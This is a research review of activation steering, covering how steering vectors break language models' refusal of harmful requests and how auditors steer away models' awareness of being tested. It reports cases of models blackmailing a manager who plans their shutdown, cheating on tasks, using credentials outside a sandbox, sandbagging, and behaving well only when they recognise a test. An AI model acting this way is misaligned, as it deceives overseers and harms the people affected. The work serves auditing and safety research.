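Li and colleagues tested steering for unrelated traits on six open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they used contrastive activation addition to make nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. They steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave each model the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench in three forms: as written, with a template that forbids the usual language of refusal, and with a template that dictates how the answer must begin. They ran each test once, with the model always picking its most likely next token.

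Under the simple templates, Li and colleagues found that steering raised the harmful compliance rate by up to 57 points and lowered it by up to 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, as one might expect, since both make a model more agreeable. A vector for coordinating with other AIs lowered it, which is much harder to explain from the vector's meaning.

Their explanation is geometric. They compared each vector with the refusal direction by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. They then measured each vector's effect as an average slope,

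slope = (rate at 1.5 − rate at −1.5) / 3

and fitted a straight line that predicts the slope from the similarity. With the template that dictates the opening, the line accounted for at least 85% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.85) in five of the models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised harmful compliance, and vectors that pointed along it lowered it.

The exception was Qwen 3B, with an R² of 0.02. Its R² was 0.66 for plain requests and 0.88 with the other template, so the poor fit seems specific to one attack on this model and doesn't show that refusal works differently in the smallest model. The fit was also looser for Qwen 14B on plain requests (0.61) and for Gemma under the template that forbids refusal language (0.64). Each line is fitted to only nine vectors, so even the correlation of −0.92 for Qwen 7B has a 95% interval of roughly −0.66 to −0.98. The relationship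 is probably real, but an auditor couldn't use it to predict one vector's effect precisely.

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. When an attack dictates the opening of Qwen 32B's reply, a vector with 0.1 more similarity to the refusal direction has, on average, a slope 19 points lower per unit of strength. For plain requests, the slope changes with similarity by about the same amount in all four Qwen sizes. The trend with model size therefore appears only when steering is combined with an attack, and some of it may reflect the length of the raw vectors, which differs between models.

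To show that steering left the models' other abilities intact, the researchers ran MMLU and a trivia test, and most scores moved by less than 5 points. The MMLU result is weak evidence for Gemma, which scored 22.0 with and without steering, below the 25 expected from guessing.

Most of the nine steering vectors tested on Qwen 14B have little effect on plain requests, but at least one has a large effect. In the paper's opening figure, steering the model towards self-awareness, with no attack, raises harmful compliance from 4% to 42%. Sampling error can't explain this shift, because the intervals for 4 and 42 out of 100 are far apart (2% to 10% and 33% to 52%). The paper's text, however, describes shifts from steering alone as typically under 15 points, and the average size of the change for this model on plain requests is only 3.3 points. These results are consistent if the 42% is an extreme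 case, since nine vectors at six non-zero strengths make 54 settings, and a single shift of 38 points adds just 0.7 to their average. An audit that reported only the average would have hidden this shift, which is the result that matters most, while reporting only the maximum would have made steering look far more dangerous than it usually was.

### Why removing the refusal component isn't enough

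If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing that overlap from the steering vector should prevent it. Li and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from each steering vector before adding the vector to the model. In most settings, this reduced the average change in harmful compliance by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen 14B with a dictated opening, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

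This is surprising because, for the same model and template, the similarity accounted for 91% of the variation between vectors. A likely reason is that refusal depends on several directions, and a vector opposing the measured one tends to oppose the others too. The measured direction would then be a good indicator of the damage but cause only a small part of it. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

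Two members of that team later searched for the harmful component instead of assuming what it was. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) learn a separate direction d for each steering vector, remove it from the vector, and rescale the remainder to the original length. They choose d to keep the model's refusals of harmful requests as strong as possible, while requiring that the vector still produce nearly the same intended behaviour and that refusals of harmless requests not rise.

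They tested the method on three behaviours (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and seven kinds of request: plain ones, three fixed templates and three automated attacks that they hadn't used to learn d. The table gives the average harmful compliance rate at a strength of 1.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
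| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The difference is even larger in the worst cases. On Llama, the original vectors reached 51.2% for one combination of behaviour and attack. Removing the refusal direction left the worst case at 51.4%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 8.3%. Li and Kasneci conclude that a given vector doesn't necessarily weaken safety through the standard refusal direction. The directions they learned for different behaviours partly overlapped, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84.

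They describe the loss of safety as separable from the steering effect, and the evidence for this is good. On average, the cleaned vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original change in behaviour. But on both Qwen models, harmful compliance fell below its level without steering, so the method did more than undo the loss of safety. This can happen because removing a well-chosen direction from a vector can reverse its effect on refusal. For example, if the first coordinate represents the intended behaviour and the second represents refusal, the vector (1, −0.2) weakens refusal slightly. Removing its component along (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.544, 0.408), which strengthens refusal.

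The two limits prevent this from going too far. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points. Harmful compliance fell 0.7 points below the unsteered model's level, which looks like the best result in the study if false refusals are ignored. With the limits in place, false refusals barely changed on everyday requests and stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered level on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

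Their results for Llama also show a weakness in the average slope that Li and colleagues used. Under one automated attack, the original vectors raised harmful compliance by 29.9 points at strength 1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. The resulting slope is only 2.1 points per unit, which looks harmless even though steering in either direction did serious damage. An auditor should look at the whole curve before summarising it.

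This matters even to an auditor who isn't testing refusal, because a vector meant to suppress a model's belief that it is being tested may also weaken refusal directly. If the steered model then answers more harmful requests, the auditor can't attribute the change to the lost belief without first checking for this direct effect.

### The first words of an answer

Xiong and colleagues found that steering models for harmless reasons made them comply with more harmful requests, even without an attack. On 400 plain harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, steering Llama 3 8B for compliance raised the share it complied with from 2% to 38.5%. Steering Llama 2 7B to write JSON raised its rate from 0% to 11.5%. Under an automated attack called CoP, Llama 2's rate was 77% without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

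They think that safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer. Because a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is

P(answer) = P(first k tokens) × P(the rest, given the first k tokens)

A response that opens with an apology will probably continue as a refusal, while one that opens in a friendly tone, or with the bracket that starts a JSON object, will most naturally continue as an answer. On this account, steering only has to change how a response opens, because ordinary text prediction then produces a continuation that fits. That would explain how a vector for a data format can weaken refusal.

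To test this, they took 125 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models gave each token of the answers. The difference was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off, as the account predicts. This shows where the two models diverge on a fixed text, but not that the early divergence causes the harmful answer. Cao and colleagues provide some indirect support, because they steered only while the model read the prompt and wrote its first three tokens, and still got high rates. However, this doesn't isolate the effect of the opening, since the model's later tokens keep drawing on the steered activations of the prompt. A better test would steer only the opening of the answer in one condition and only the rest in another.

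If steering makes each attack attempt slightly more likely to succeed, it can make repeated attempts much more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 33%. If steering raises the chance per attempt to 10%, that figure rises to 88%. The effect of the same steering might therefore look mild in a test with plain requests but severe under a persistent attack, so an auditor should record how many attempts each reported success rate allows.

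The damage also depends on how the developer makes the vector. Xiong and colleagues added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to make the compliance vector. With the new vector, Llama 3's rate on plain requests was 5%, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering. Under CoP, the rate with the new vector was 76%, close to the unsteered model's 73%. Xiong and colleagues recommend that developers test the steered version of a model before release, and again whenever the vector, layers or strength change.

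### A vector from insecure code

Cao and colleagues derived their vectors using emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Then they ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests, averaged the differences between their activations, and added the resulting vector to the original model. None of these requests appears in the safety benchmarks.

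| Model | StrongREJECT: original / fine-tuned / steered | HEx-PHI: original / fine-tuned / steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 / 11.5 / 18.2% | 0.3 / 21.7 / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 / 13.4 / 19.8% | 0.0 / 26.3 / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 / 19.8 / 23.3% | 0.0 / 28.7 / 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 / 21.7 / 57.5% | 4.3 / 32.7 / 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 / 1.9 / 11.2% | 2.7 / 6.7 / 15.3% |
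| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 / 0.6 / 20.5% | 4.3 / 8.0 / 34.0% |

The steered model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one in every case. Its harmful answers also contained less stray programming code, a common side effect of this kind of fine-tuning. The researchers repeated the procedure on the 27-billion-parameter model with secure code. The resulting vector produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. So the insecure code contributed something that the procedure alone did not. Oddly, the model fine-tuned on secure code did become less safe, with rates of 9.9% and 15%, although the vector taken from it did not make answers harmful.

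Cao and colleagues broaden the source of the steering vector more than the outcome they measure. They call the misalignment broad because it covers many categories of harmful request, from fraud to physical harm, but they still count only harmful compliance. In the original work on emergent misalignment, researchers asked models open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. They stress that a model can keep refusing direct harmful requests while its answers to such questions get worse. A test made only of harmful requests would miss misalignment that appears only in those open-ended answers.

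### Safety behaviours without a usable measure

Xiong and colleagues list other properties they did not measure that steering might damage, including truthfulness, bias, privacy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and how it prioritises conflicting instructions. An auditor could adapt the refusal method to some of these fairly easily. To test privacy, the auditor can plant a secret in the prompt and count the answers that reveal it. The auditor can also count breakouts from a restricted environment, as in Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, where the model either uses outside credentials or doesn't.

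Sabotage is much harder to count. If a steered model writes code with a subtle flaw, it may have sabotaged the task, or the vector may have made it a worse programmer. In refusal tests, testers handle the equivalent problem by setting incoherent answers aside, but flawed code can be coherent. Tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, have the same problem, because sandbagging and ordinary damage from steering would both lower the score.

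Deception is also hard to measure, because a false statement is a lie only if the model knows the truth. Auditors usually establish what a model knows by asking it in a neutral setting. Steering may change what the model knows as well as how it answers, so auditors would have to ask again with the vector applied, and the vector might distort that answer too.

These behaviours are also likely to be rare in a model that is ready for release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their rate from 1% to 3%, an auditor needs about 770 scenarios with steering and another 770 without. Running these takes little compute when each scenario is a single question, but much more when the model has to work on a long task before it has a chance to sabotage it.

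## Testing whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

Counting misbehaviour in a test is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. A model may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, openly or only internally, that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an unusual case from BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which made it look more capable than it was. In a safety test, the worry is that a model that recognises the test will look better behaved than it is.

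Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of an auditor's scenarios. It misbehaves at rate m₁ when it suspects a test and at rate m₀ when it doesn't. The auditor sees

observed rate = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀

In real use, the model has less reason to suspect a test, so its rate of misbehaviour should be closer to m₀, the rate when it is not suspicious. The worst case is a model that never misbehaves when suspicious. Then m₁ = 0, and m₀ is the observed rate divided by (1 − a), where a is the share of scenarios that arouse suspicion. If the auditor observes misbehaviour in 1% of scenarios, m₀ is about 1.8% when a is 43%, 10% when a is 90%, and 100% when a is 99%. Moderate awareness can therefore hide only a limited amount of misbehaviour, as long as the scenarios that arouse suspicion are otherwise like the rest. They may not be, because the scenarios that tempt the model most are often also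 the most contrived.

Developers rely on these tests when they argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's alignment assessment to support its claim that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by the journalist Kumari, reports that Anthropic considers its current measures of awareness imperfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues that if models often know about an audit and can strategically hide their misalignment, we shouldn't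 expect the audit to catch even a coherently misaligned model.

### Steering a model to believe the situation is real

Steering is meant to let an auditor estimate m₀ directly. The auditor computes a direction in the model's activations from pairs of prompts that differ in whether they describe a test or real deployment. The auditor then runs the same alignment tests with and without pushing the activations towards deployment. If the model misbehaves more with the push, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

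The auditor also needs to check whether steering changed the model's belief that it is being tested. Subtracting an "awareness" vector always lowers the activation along that vector, even if the belief is unchanged, so measuring along the same vector is circular. A useful check needs a separate measure, such as the model's written reasoning or a direction estimated from different prompts and read at a later layer.

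| Awareness, measured separately | Misbehaviour | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises more than under unrelated vectors | Good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test |
| Falls | Rises about as much as under unrelated vectors | The rise may have nothing to do with awareness |
| Falls | Stays the same | Some evidence against dependence, in these scenarios |
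| Stays the same | Rises or stays the same | Little about dependence, because the belief may not have changed |

The clearest result, in the top row, is evidence that the model's belief about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour, and it gives the auditor a rough idea of how much. But the auditor can't use even this result to estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering may make the model more certain that a situation is real than it would ever be with an actual customer, and customers' requests may rarely contain the temptation that the auditor built into the scenario.

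### A model with a known difference

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows how the model behaves when it isn't being watched, so they can't check whether steering brought out that behaviour. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, solved this problem by training a model to behave differently under test in a way they had chosen. The behaviour was writing type hints, optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable or function handles. Type hints are harmless and easy to count.

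The researchers first trained the model further on documents about its own behaviour. Some said that it uses type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, and others said that it can recognise a certain cue as a sure sign of a test. The researchers then used expert iteration to train the model to write type hints in evaluation settings. In this method, a model generates many answers and is trained on the ones that show the desired behaviour. The finished model wrote more type hints in evaluation contexts than in deployment ones. Because the researchers could observe it in both, they could compare the steered model with known behaviour.

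Steering suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it write code during evaluation as it did in deployment. The researchers computed the steering vector from the original model, before any of this training. A vector from the trained model might have included the learned link between evaluation and type hints, so steering with it could have removed type hints directly, without changing what the model believed about its situation. The original model hadn't learned that link, so its vector is much less likely to have worked that way.

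An auditor could do the same with a vector from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), provided the model's internal representation of a test hasn't changed too much since then. Heidari and colleagues compared checkpoints of Olmo3, a family of open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. The directions separating tests from deployment were almost identical across the three later stages of training, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the direction in the base model, which had learned only to predict text, was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. An auditor would probably do better with a checkpoint from after the first round of instruction training than with the base model.

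The type-hint experiment is good evidence that the method can work, but it was an easy case in some ways. The documents explicitly connected tests with type hints, whereas a model that picked up a similar habit during ordinary training might connect it with tests less clearly. Type hints also don't conflict with anything else the model learned. A model that stops suspecting a test still has other reasons not to blackmail anyone, so if steering doesn't bring out blackmail, that result is harder to interpret than a failure to change how a model writes Python.

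### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, but this count is becoming less useful. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, in both Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7. Such training may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor but doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A transcript that never mentions a test would then be weak evidence that the model hadn't recognised one.

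*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* applied linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could separate test prompts from real ones, and they correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests. This suggests that the model already represents those evaluations as artificial, whether or not its output mentions this.

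Heidari and colleagues made a broader comparison of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used the same 16 pairs of prompts as Hua and colleagues, in which the model learns that it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and computed a direction from them at each layer. They then checked whether the direction could distinguish real conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. For a random pair of one conversation and one question, the direction at its best layer ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in topic and format, so some of this success may not come from recognising a test.

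The models hardly ever mentioned a test. A judge model rated 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically), and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The internal direction also predicted the scores poorly. Its correlation with them stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and random directions did at least as well in four of the six models.

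The correlation for Qwen3-32B couldn't have been high, because about 5% of its answers scored above 0. When one measure takes the same value 95% of the time, even a perfect ranking on the other gives a rank correlation of only about 0.39. The model's best correlation was 0.188, about half of that, and random directions reached 0.134. There may be a weak relationship between the two measures in this model, but an auditor couldn't use the internal measure to predict what the model will write.

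Steering nevertheless changed what the models wrote. When the researchers pushed activations towards the evaluation end, the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Pushing towards the deployment end, as an auditor would, didn't consistently lower the rating, because it was already close to zero. If a model almost never mentions a test, its stated awareness can't fall much further, so the auditor has no easy way to confirm that the push worked.

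### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 as part of the alignment assessment before its release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that the model had become more aware of tests during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation had activated more often. Anthropic steered along some of these features and along directions from pairs of prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or as real. The model then said less often that it was in a test. Anthropic intervened only at the middle layer. It also steered in tests where the model hadn't voiced any suspicion, in case the model was suspicious without saying so.

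Fiction is different from a test, though. A model may write a blackmail letter for a character in a novel because nobody will get hurt. If steering makes the same scenario seem real, the model could behave better because there now appears to be a victim, or worse because the scenario no longer looks like a test. Steering from "fictional" to "real" could have both effects and leave the overall rate of misbehaviour roughly unchanged.

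Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos's activations, then studied the effect of suppressing it. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* describes a July 2026 study in which Anthropic returned to Sonnet 4.5. In the test scenario, the model is an email assistant and learns that a manager who plans to shut it down is hiding an extramarital affair. The unmodified model never blackmailed him. The researchers then used a new method called the J-lens, which finds internal representations that can influence what a model says later. They found that the concepts "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model began to answer. When they suppressed these concepts, the model sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

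This is probably the most direct evidence that a released model behaved well in a test partly because it recognised the test. In a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, the model went from never blackmailing to sometimes doing so after researchers targeted its belief that it was being tested. The Insider's account doesn't give the blackmail rate or the results of suppressing unrelated concepts. According to the account, a model without any of these internal representations still writes fluently and remembers facts but can no longer reason in several steps. Suppressing two concepts is a far smaller change, but it might still make the model reason slightly worse, which might itself make blackmail more likely.

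### Moving a book to another shelf

A team at the UK AI Security Institute found strong reasons to take this possibility seriously. The team repeated Anthropic's steering approach from the Opus 4.6 audit on GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026. It used a blackmail scenario that Anthropic has also used, steered at all layers at once, and ran mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the steering hadn't ruined the model's abilities. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* (Smith), an AI-generated news summary, reports these findings but gives no blackmail rates, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

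Besides vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness, the team tried vectors from contrasts that have nothing to do with tests or ethics. One contrasted a sentence about a woman placing a book on the top shelf with a sentence about her placing it on the bottom shelf. This vector affected blackmail about as much as one meant to suppress evaluation awareness. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it frequently said that it was in an evaluation and didn't blackmail anyone.

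Steering in opposite directions had opposite effects on the blackmail rate, and the model's scores on ordinary tasks didn't collapse. General damage doesn't explain this very well, because if any large push simply made the model worse at thinking, both directions should have changed the blackmail rate in the same way. Something in the difference between the two sets of examples used to compute the steering direction apparently overlaps with whatever affects the model's decision.

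Evaluation awareness may still be related to blackmail in GLM-5, even given the shelf result. Stated awareness was common where blackmail was absent, as one would expect if the shelf vector incidentally changed the model's suspicion, which then changed its behaviour. In that case, the shelf vector would be an imprecise way of steering awareness. Stated awareness and the absence of blackmail could also have a common cause, such as a change in how carefully the model reads the scenario. Some of the team's results don't fit a simple explanation. For example, one vector made the model mention a test less often and also made it less likely to misbehave when it didn't mention one.

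The replication therefore casts more doubt on inferences from a single vector than on the underlying idea. A rise in blackmail after steering towards "deployment" isn't enough to show that suppressing awareness caused the rise if steering towards something unrelated, such as a bottom shelf, has about the same effect. The researchers think Anthropic's experiments probably do reveal real gaming of evaluations, but they want more work before anyone relies on the results. An auditor would at least need a set of unrelated vectors for comparison, because a single one might have an unusually large or small effect.

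The team also tried vectors that leave the model aware of the test but change what it thinks the test is for, such as measuring its capability instead of its safety. These seemed at least as effective in preliminary results. This approach is attractive because the model only has to stop thinking that the auditor cares whether it behaves well, rather than accept an implausible story as real.

### Who grades the answer

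A model's representation of a test may include who will grade it and how. In 2026 researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with a vector derived from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt described a script checking the answer and the other described a person evaluating it. Both prompts describe an evaluation, so the vector should capture little about whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

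The steering still affected a wide range of behaviour. Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to let a person die in one scenario and to leak company secrets in another, and lowered its score on TruthfulQA. Steering towards the human grader generally did the opposite. In 100 coding tasks that accidentally allowed the model to look up the solution, it did so 6 times when steered towards the human grader, 11 times without steering and 15 times when steered towards the automated one. But in text-based adventure games, steering towards the automated grader made the model less deceptive, though more violent, and in a blackmail scenario it behaved slightly better. The researchers suspect that the model has learned different personalities for different settings, including a ruthless one for tasks that a program scores. They present this as an early result and aren't sure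 how to interpret it.

A quick repetition with fewer prompts added a random vector of the same size. These are the shares of runs with misbehaviour when steering at a strength of 0.3 in each direction:

| Vector | Letting a person die: −0.3 / +0.3 | Leaking: −0.3 / +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader (+) versus human grader (−) | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

For the scenario in which a person dies, the difference between the two ends is 70 points with the grader vector and 18 with the random one, so the grader vector seems to have an effect beyond that of a random vector. The leaking scenario provides much weaker evidence, because the grader vector moves the rate by 58 points but the random vector moves it by 46 in the other direction. At a third of this strength, both vectors move it by 16 points. An auditor who tested only for leaking, and only with the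 grader vector, would have seen a large change without knowing that a random vector could cause one of similar size.

The same replication also tested which part of the contrast mattered. A script usually checks whether an answer is correct, while a person judges its overall quality, so the original prompts changed both the grader and what the grader rewards. Removing the difference between a script and a person from the vector left its effect nearly the same (22% and 92% in the scenario with the death, and 38% and 92% for leaking). The name researchers give a vector is therefore only a guess about what it changes in the model.

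The pairs that Heidari and colleagues took from Hua and colleagues could distort tests of evaluation awareness, because they contrast a real user with an AI evaluator and so differ in human versus machine as well as real use versus test. Steering towards "deployment" with a vector built from these pairs may also steer towards "human". In Qwen3.6-27B, steering towards a human grader often improved behaviour, which could suppress some of the misbehaviour that the auditor is trying to reveal. We don't know how much this matters in other models, but an auditor can avoid the problem fairly easily by writing some pairs in which a person runs the test and some in which another program is the real user.

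### Prevalence and effect in Claude Mythos 5.2

The most recent dispute is about Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with a serious effort to measure awareness but argues that the system card gives too little information about how that awareness affects behaviour. In the automated behavioural audit, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on a scale from 1 to 10. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

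The scores come from an investigator that examines each transcript with interpretability tools and a judge that rates the findings. A score of 6 or higher means that the model internally treats the situation as a test and that this shapes a concrete choice. A score from 2 to 5 means either that the evidence is weak or that the awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. The 43% figure counts only transcripts that scored 6 or higher, so the share in which the model recognised a test could be a good deal higher. A higher share would raise the worst-case estimate. A model that suspects a test 43% of the time could misbehave at most about 1.8 times as often without suspicion as it does overall, but if it suspects a test 80% of the time, the limit rises to five times.

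cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This criticism seems right, even though the scoring rule already requires an effect on some choice. The choice might be to mention the test, to read the instructions more carefully, or to leave a password alone that the model would otherwise have used. Only the last of these would make the audit's results misleading, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

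Anthropic's figures suggest that two models can recognise tests about equally often and still behave very differently. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had awareness scores of 35% and 36%. In the weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.1 used credentials or files from outside in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in only 3.3%, Help Net Security reports. The scores come from different scenarios, so the comparison is rough. Either Opus 5.5 really is more careful, or recognising a test affects it more strongly.

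An outside experiment suggests the strength of the effect can change between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable a task it could complete by cheating, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it.

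peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days. To limit the cost, the experiment tried only one change to the prompt, the most telling one from an earlier post. The line may also have acted as a warning to behave, as well as information about the setting. And it shows what happens when suspicion goes up, while an auditor needs to know what happens when suspicion goes down. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, it might cheat in more than 34% of runs when it has no suspicion at all.

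Further evidence suggests that Fable 5.2's good results on such tasks don't carry over to others. On the benchmark that peralice helps to develop, which is full of opportunities to cheat, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed scoring method on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark. peralice thinks that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, and has improved only at avoiding traps it can recognise.

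Besides these tests, Anthropic uses monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing and interpretability research. The transcripts are especially helpful here because they show the model doing real work, although serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in them. To answer cheema's criticism directly, Anthropic could rerun the sandbox scenarios, first with awareness suppressed and then with unrelated vectors of the same size, and publish those rates next to the 3.1% it has already reported.

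## Separating a targeted effect from general damage

When a steered model starts answering harmful requests, the auditor knows that a safeguard has failed but not why. The steering may have changed the representation the auditor targeted, such as refusal. It may have changed another that matters for safety, such as the model's recognition that a request is harmful. Or it may have disrupted the model so much that it does everything less reliably, including refusing. Specificity is the degree to which steering changes only the intended behaviour.

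The cause of a failure hardly matters for the removal claim, because a usable answer helps an attacker however the safeguard broke. It matters a great deal for the dependence claim. If a model resorts to blackmail because steering left it unable to follow the scenario, the auditor has learned nothing about whether it behaves well only when it suspects a test. The cause also matters for the margin claim, because a safeguard that fails only when the whole model is failing may have plenty of margin.

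### What each control can rule out

| Control | Question it addresses | Result that points to a targeted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Would any push of this size break the safeguard? | Much smaller effect |
| Vectors from unrelated contrasts | Would any meaningful change of topic or style break it? | Much smaller effect |
| The reversed direction | Does the safeguard fail whichever way the push goes? | Safeguard unchanged or stronger |
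| Ordinary capability tests | Does the model still work? | Scores close to the unsteered model's |
| Harmless requests | Did the steering change ordinary answers too? | Answers still correct and on topic |

Random directions are the easiest control to run, but an auditor needs more than one or two of them. A vector with no special effect on the safeguard will still have a larger effect than a single random vector half the time, but it will have a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors only one time in 20. An auditor who tries 50 directions and reports the best one should compare it with the best of 50 random directions, because the best of a large set can be far above the average. When Korznikov and colleagues steered a Llama model with each of 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, the average feature broke refusal on 4.6 of 100 harmful requests, and the best one broke it on 35.

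A random vector of equal length is an imperfect comparison because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. A vector computed from contrasting prompts tends to lie along directions the model uses, and a random one mostly doesn't, so the model may react to it differently even at the same length. Vectors from unrelated contrasts are better in this respect. The post *Rogue scalpel*, by one of Korznikov's co-authors, gives results for difference-in-means vectors that steer Llama 3.1 8B towards a language. The harmful compliance rate was 12.4% for Russian, 9.9% for Turkish, 2.4% for French and 0.9% for Arabic. If an auditor's own vector produced a rate of 8%, that would look unusually high compared with Arabic but not with Russian. The auditor should therefore choose the whole set of unrelated contrasts before seeing any results.

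Reversing the vector is a good check for disruption. If adding the vector and subtracting it both weaken the safeguard, as happened with Li and Kasneci's original vectors on Llama under one automated attack, disruption is a likely explanation. Opposite effects make disruption less likely, but they don't prove that the vector changed what its name suggests, as the bookshelf vector in the GLM-5 replication showed.

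The auditor has to choose a capability-loss limit, the largest drop in ordinary performance at which a steered result still counts. The kind of capability test matters as much as the limit, because a multiple-choice question requires only a single letter and can miss damage that builds up over a long answer. If steering gives each sentence a 2% chance of going wrong, a one-sentence answer has no errors 98% of the time, but a 30-sentence answer has none only 55% of the time. An auditor who measures safety on long answers should measure capability on long answers too.

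Harmless requests can help show whether steering has caused general damage if they resemble the harmful ones in form and length. Graders can also check the answers for accuracy without handling dangerous information. For an alignment scenario, the auditor can give the steered model the same story without the temptation and ask who is shutting down whom, and why. A model that can't answer probably didn't understand the original scenario either.

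None of these controls separates a loss of refusal from a loss of the ability to recognise harm. One way to tell them apart is to ask the steered model whether a request is harmful, without asking it to carry the request out. A model that labels a harmful request correctly but still complies with it has lost only its refusal. There is some evidence for both kinds of loss. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a feature for "brand identity", and in one case the model refused to write a scam email and then wrote one. In others it presented its answer as fiction. Those answers are coherent, and the disclaimers suggest that the model still recognised the harm. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, found that steering for harmless purposes moved harmful prompts towards the region of activation space that harmless prompts occupy, as one would expect if the model had become worse at telling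 them apart.

### How much damage random directions do

The most extensive data on random directions come from Korznikov and colleagues. They tested 1,000 random directions per model on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, all of which the unsteered models refused. For each model they chose a steering strength that left MMLU scores nearly intact. This was 0.75 times the average activation size for Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and 0.5 times for Qwen2.5 7B.

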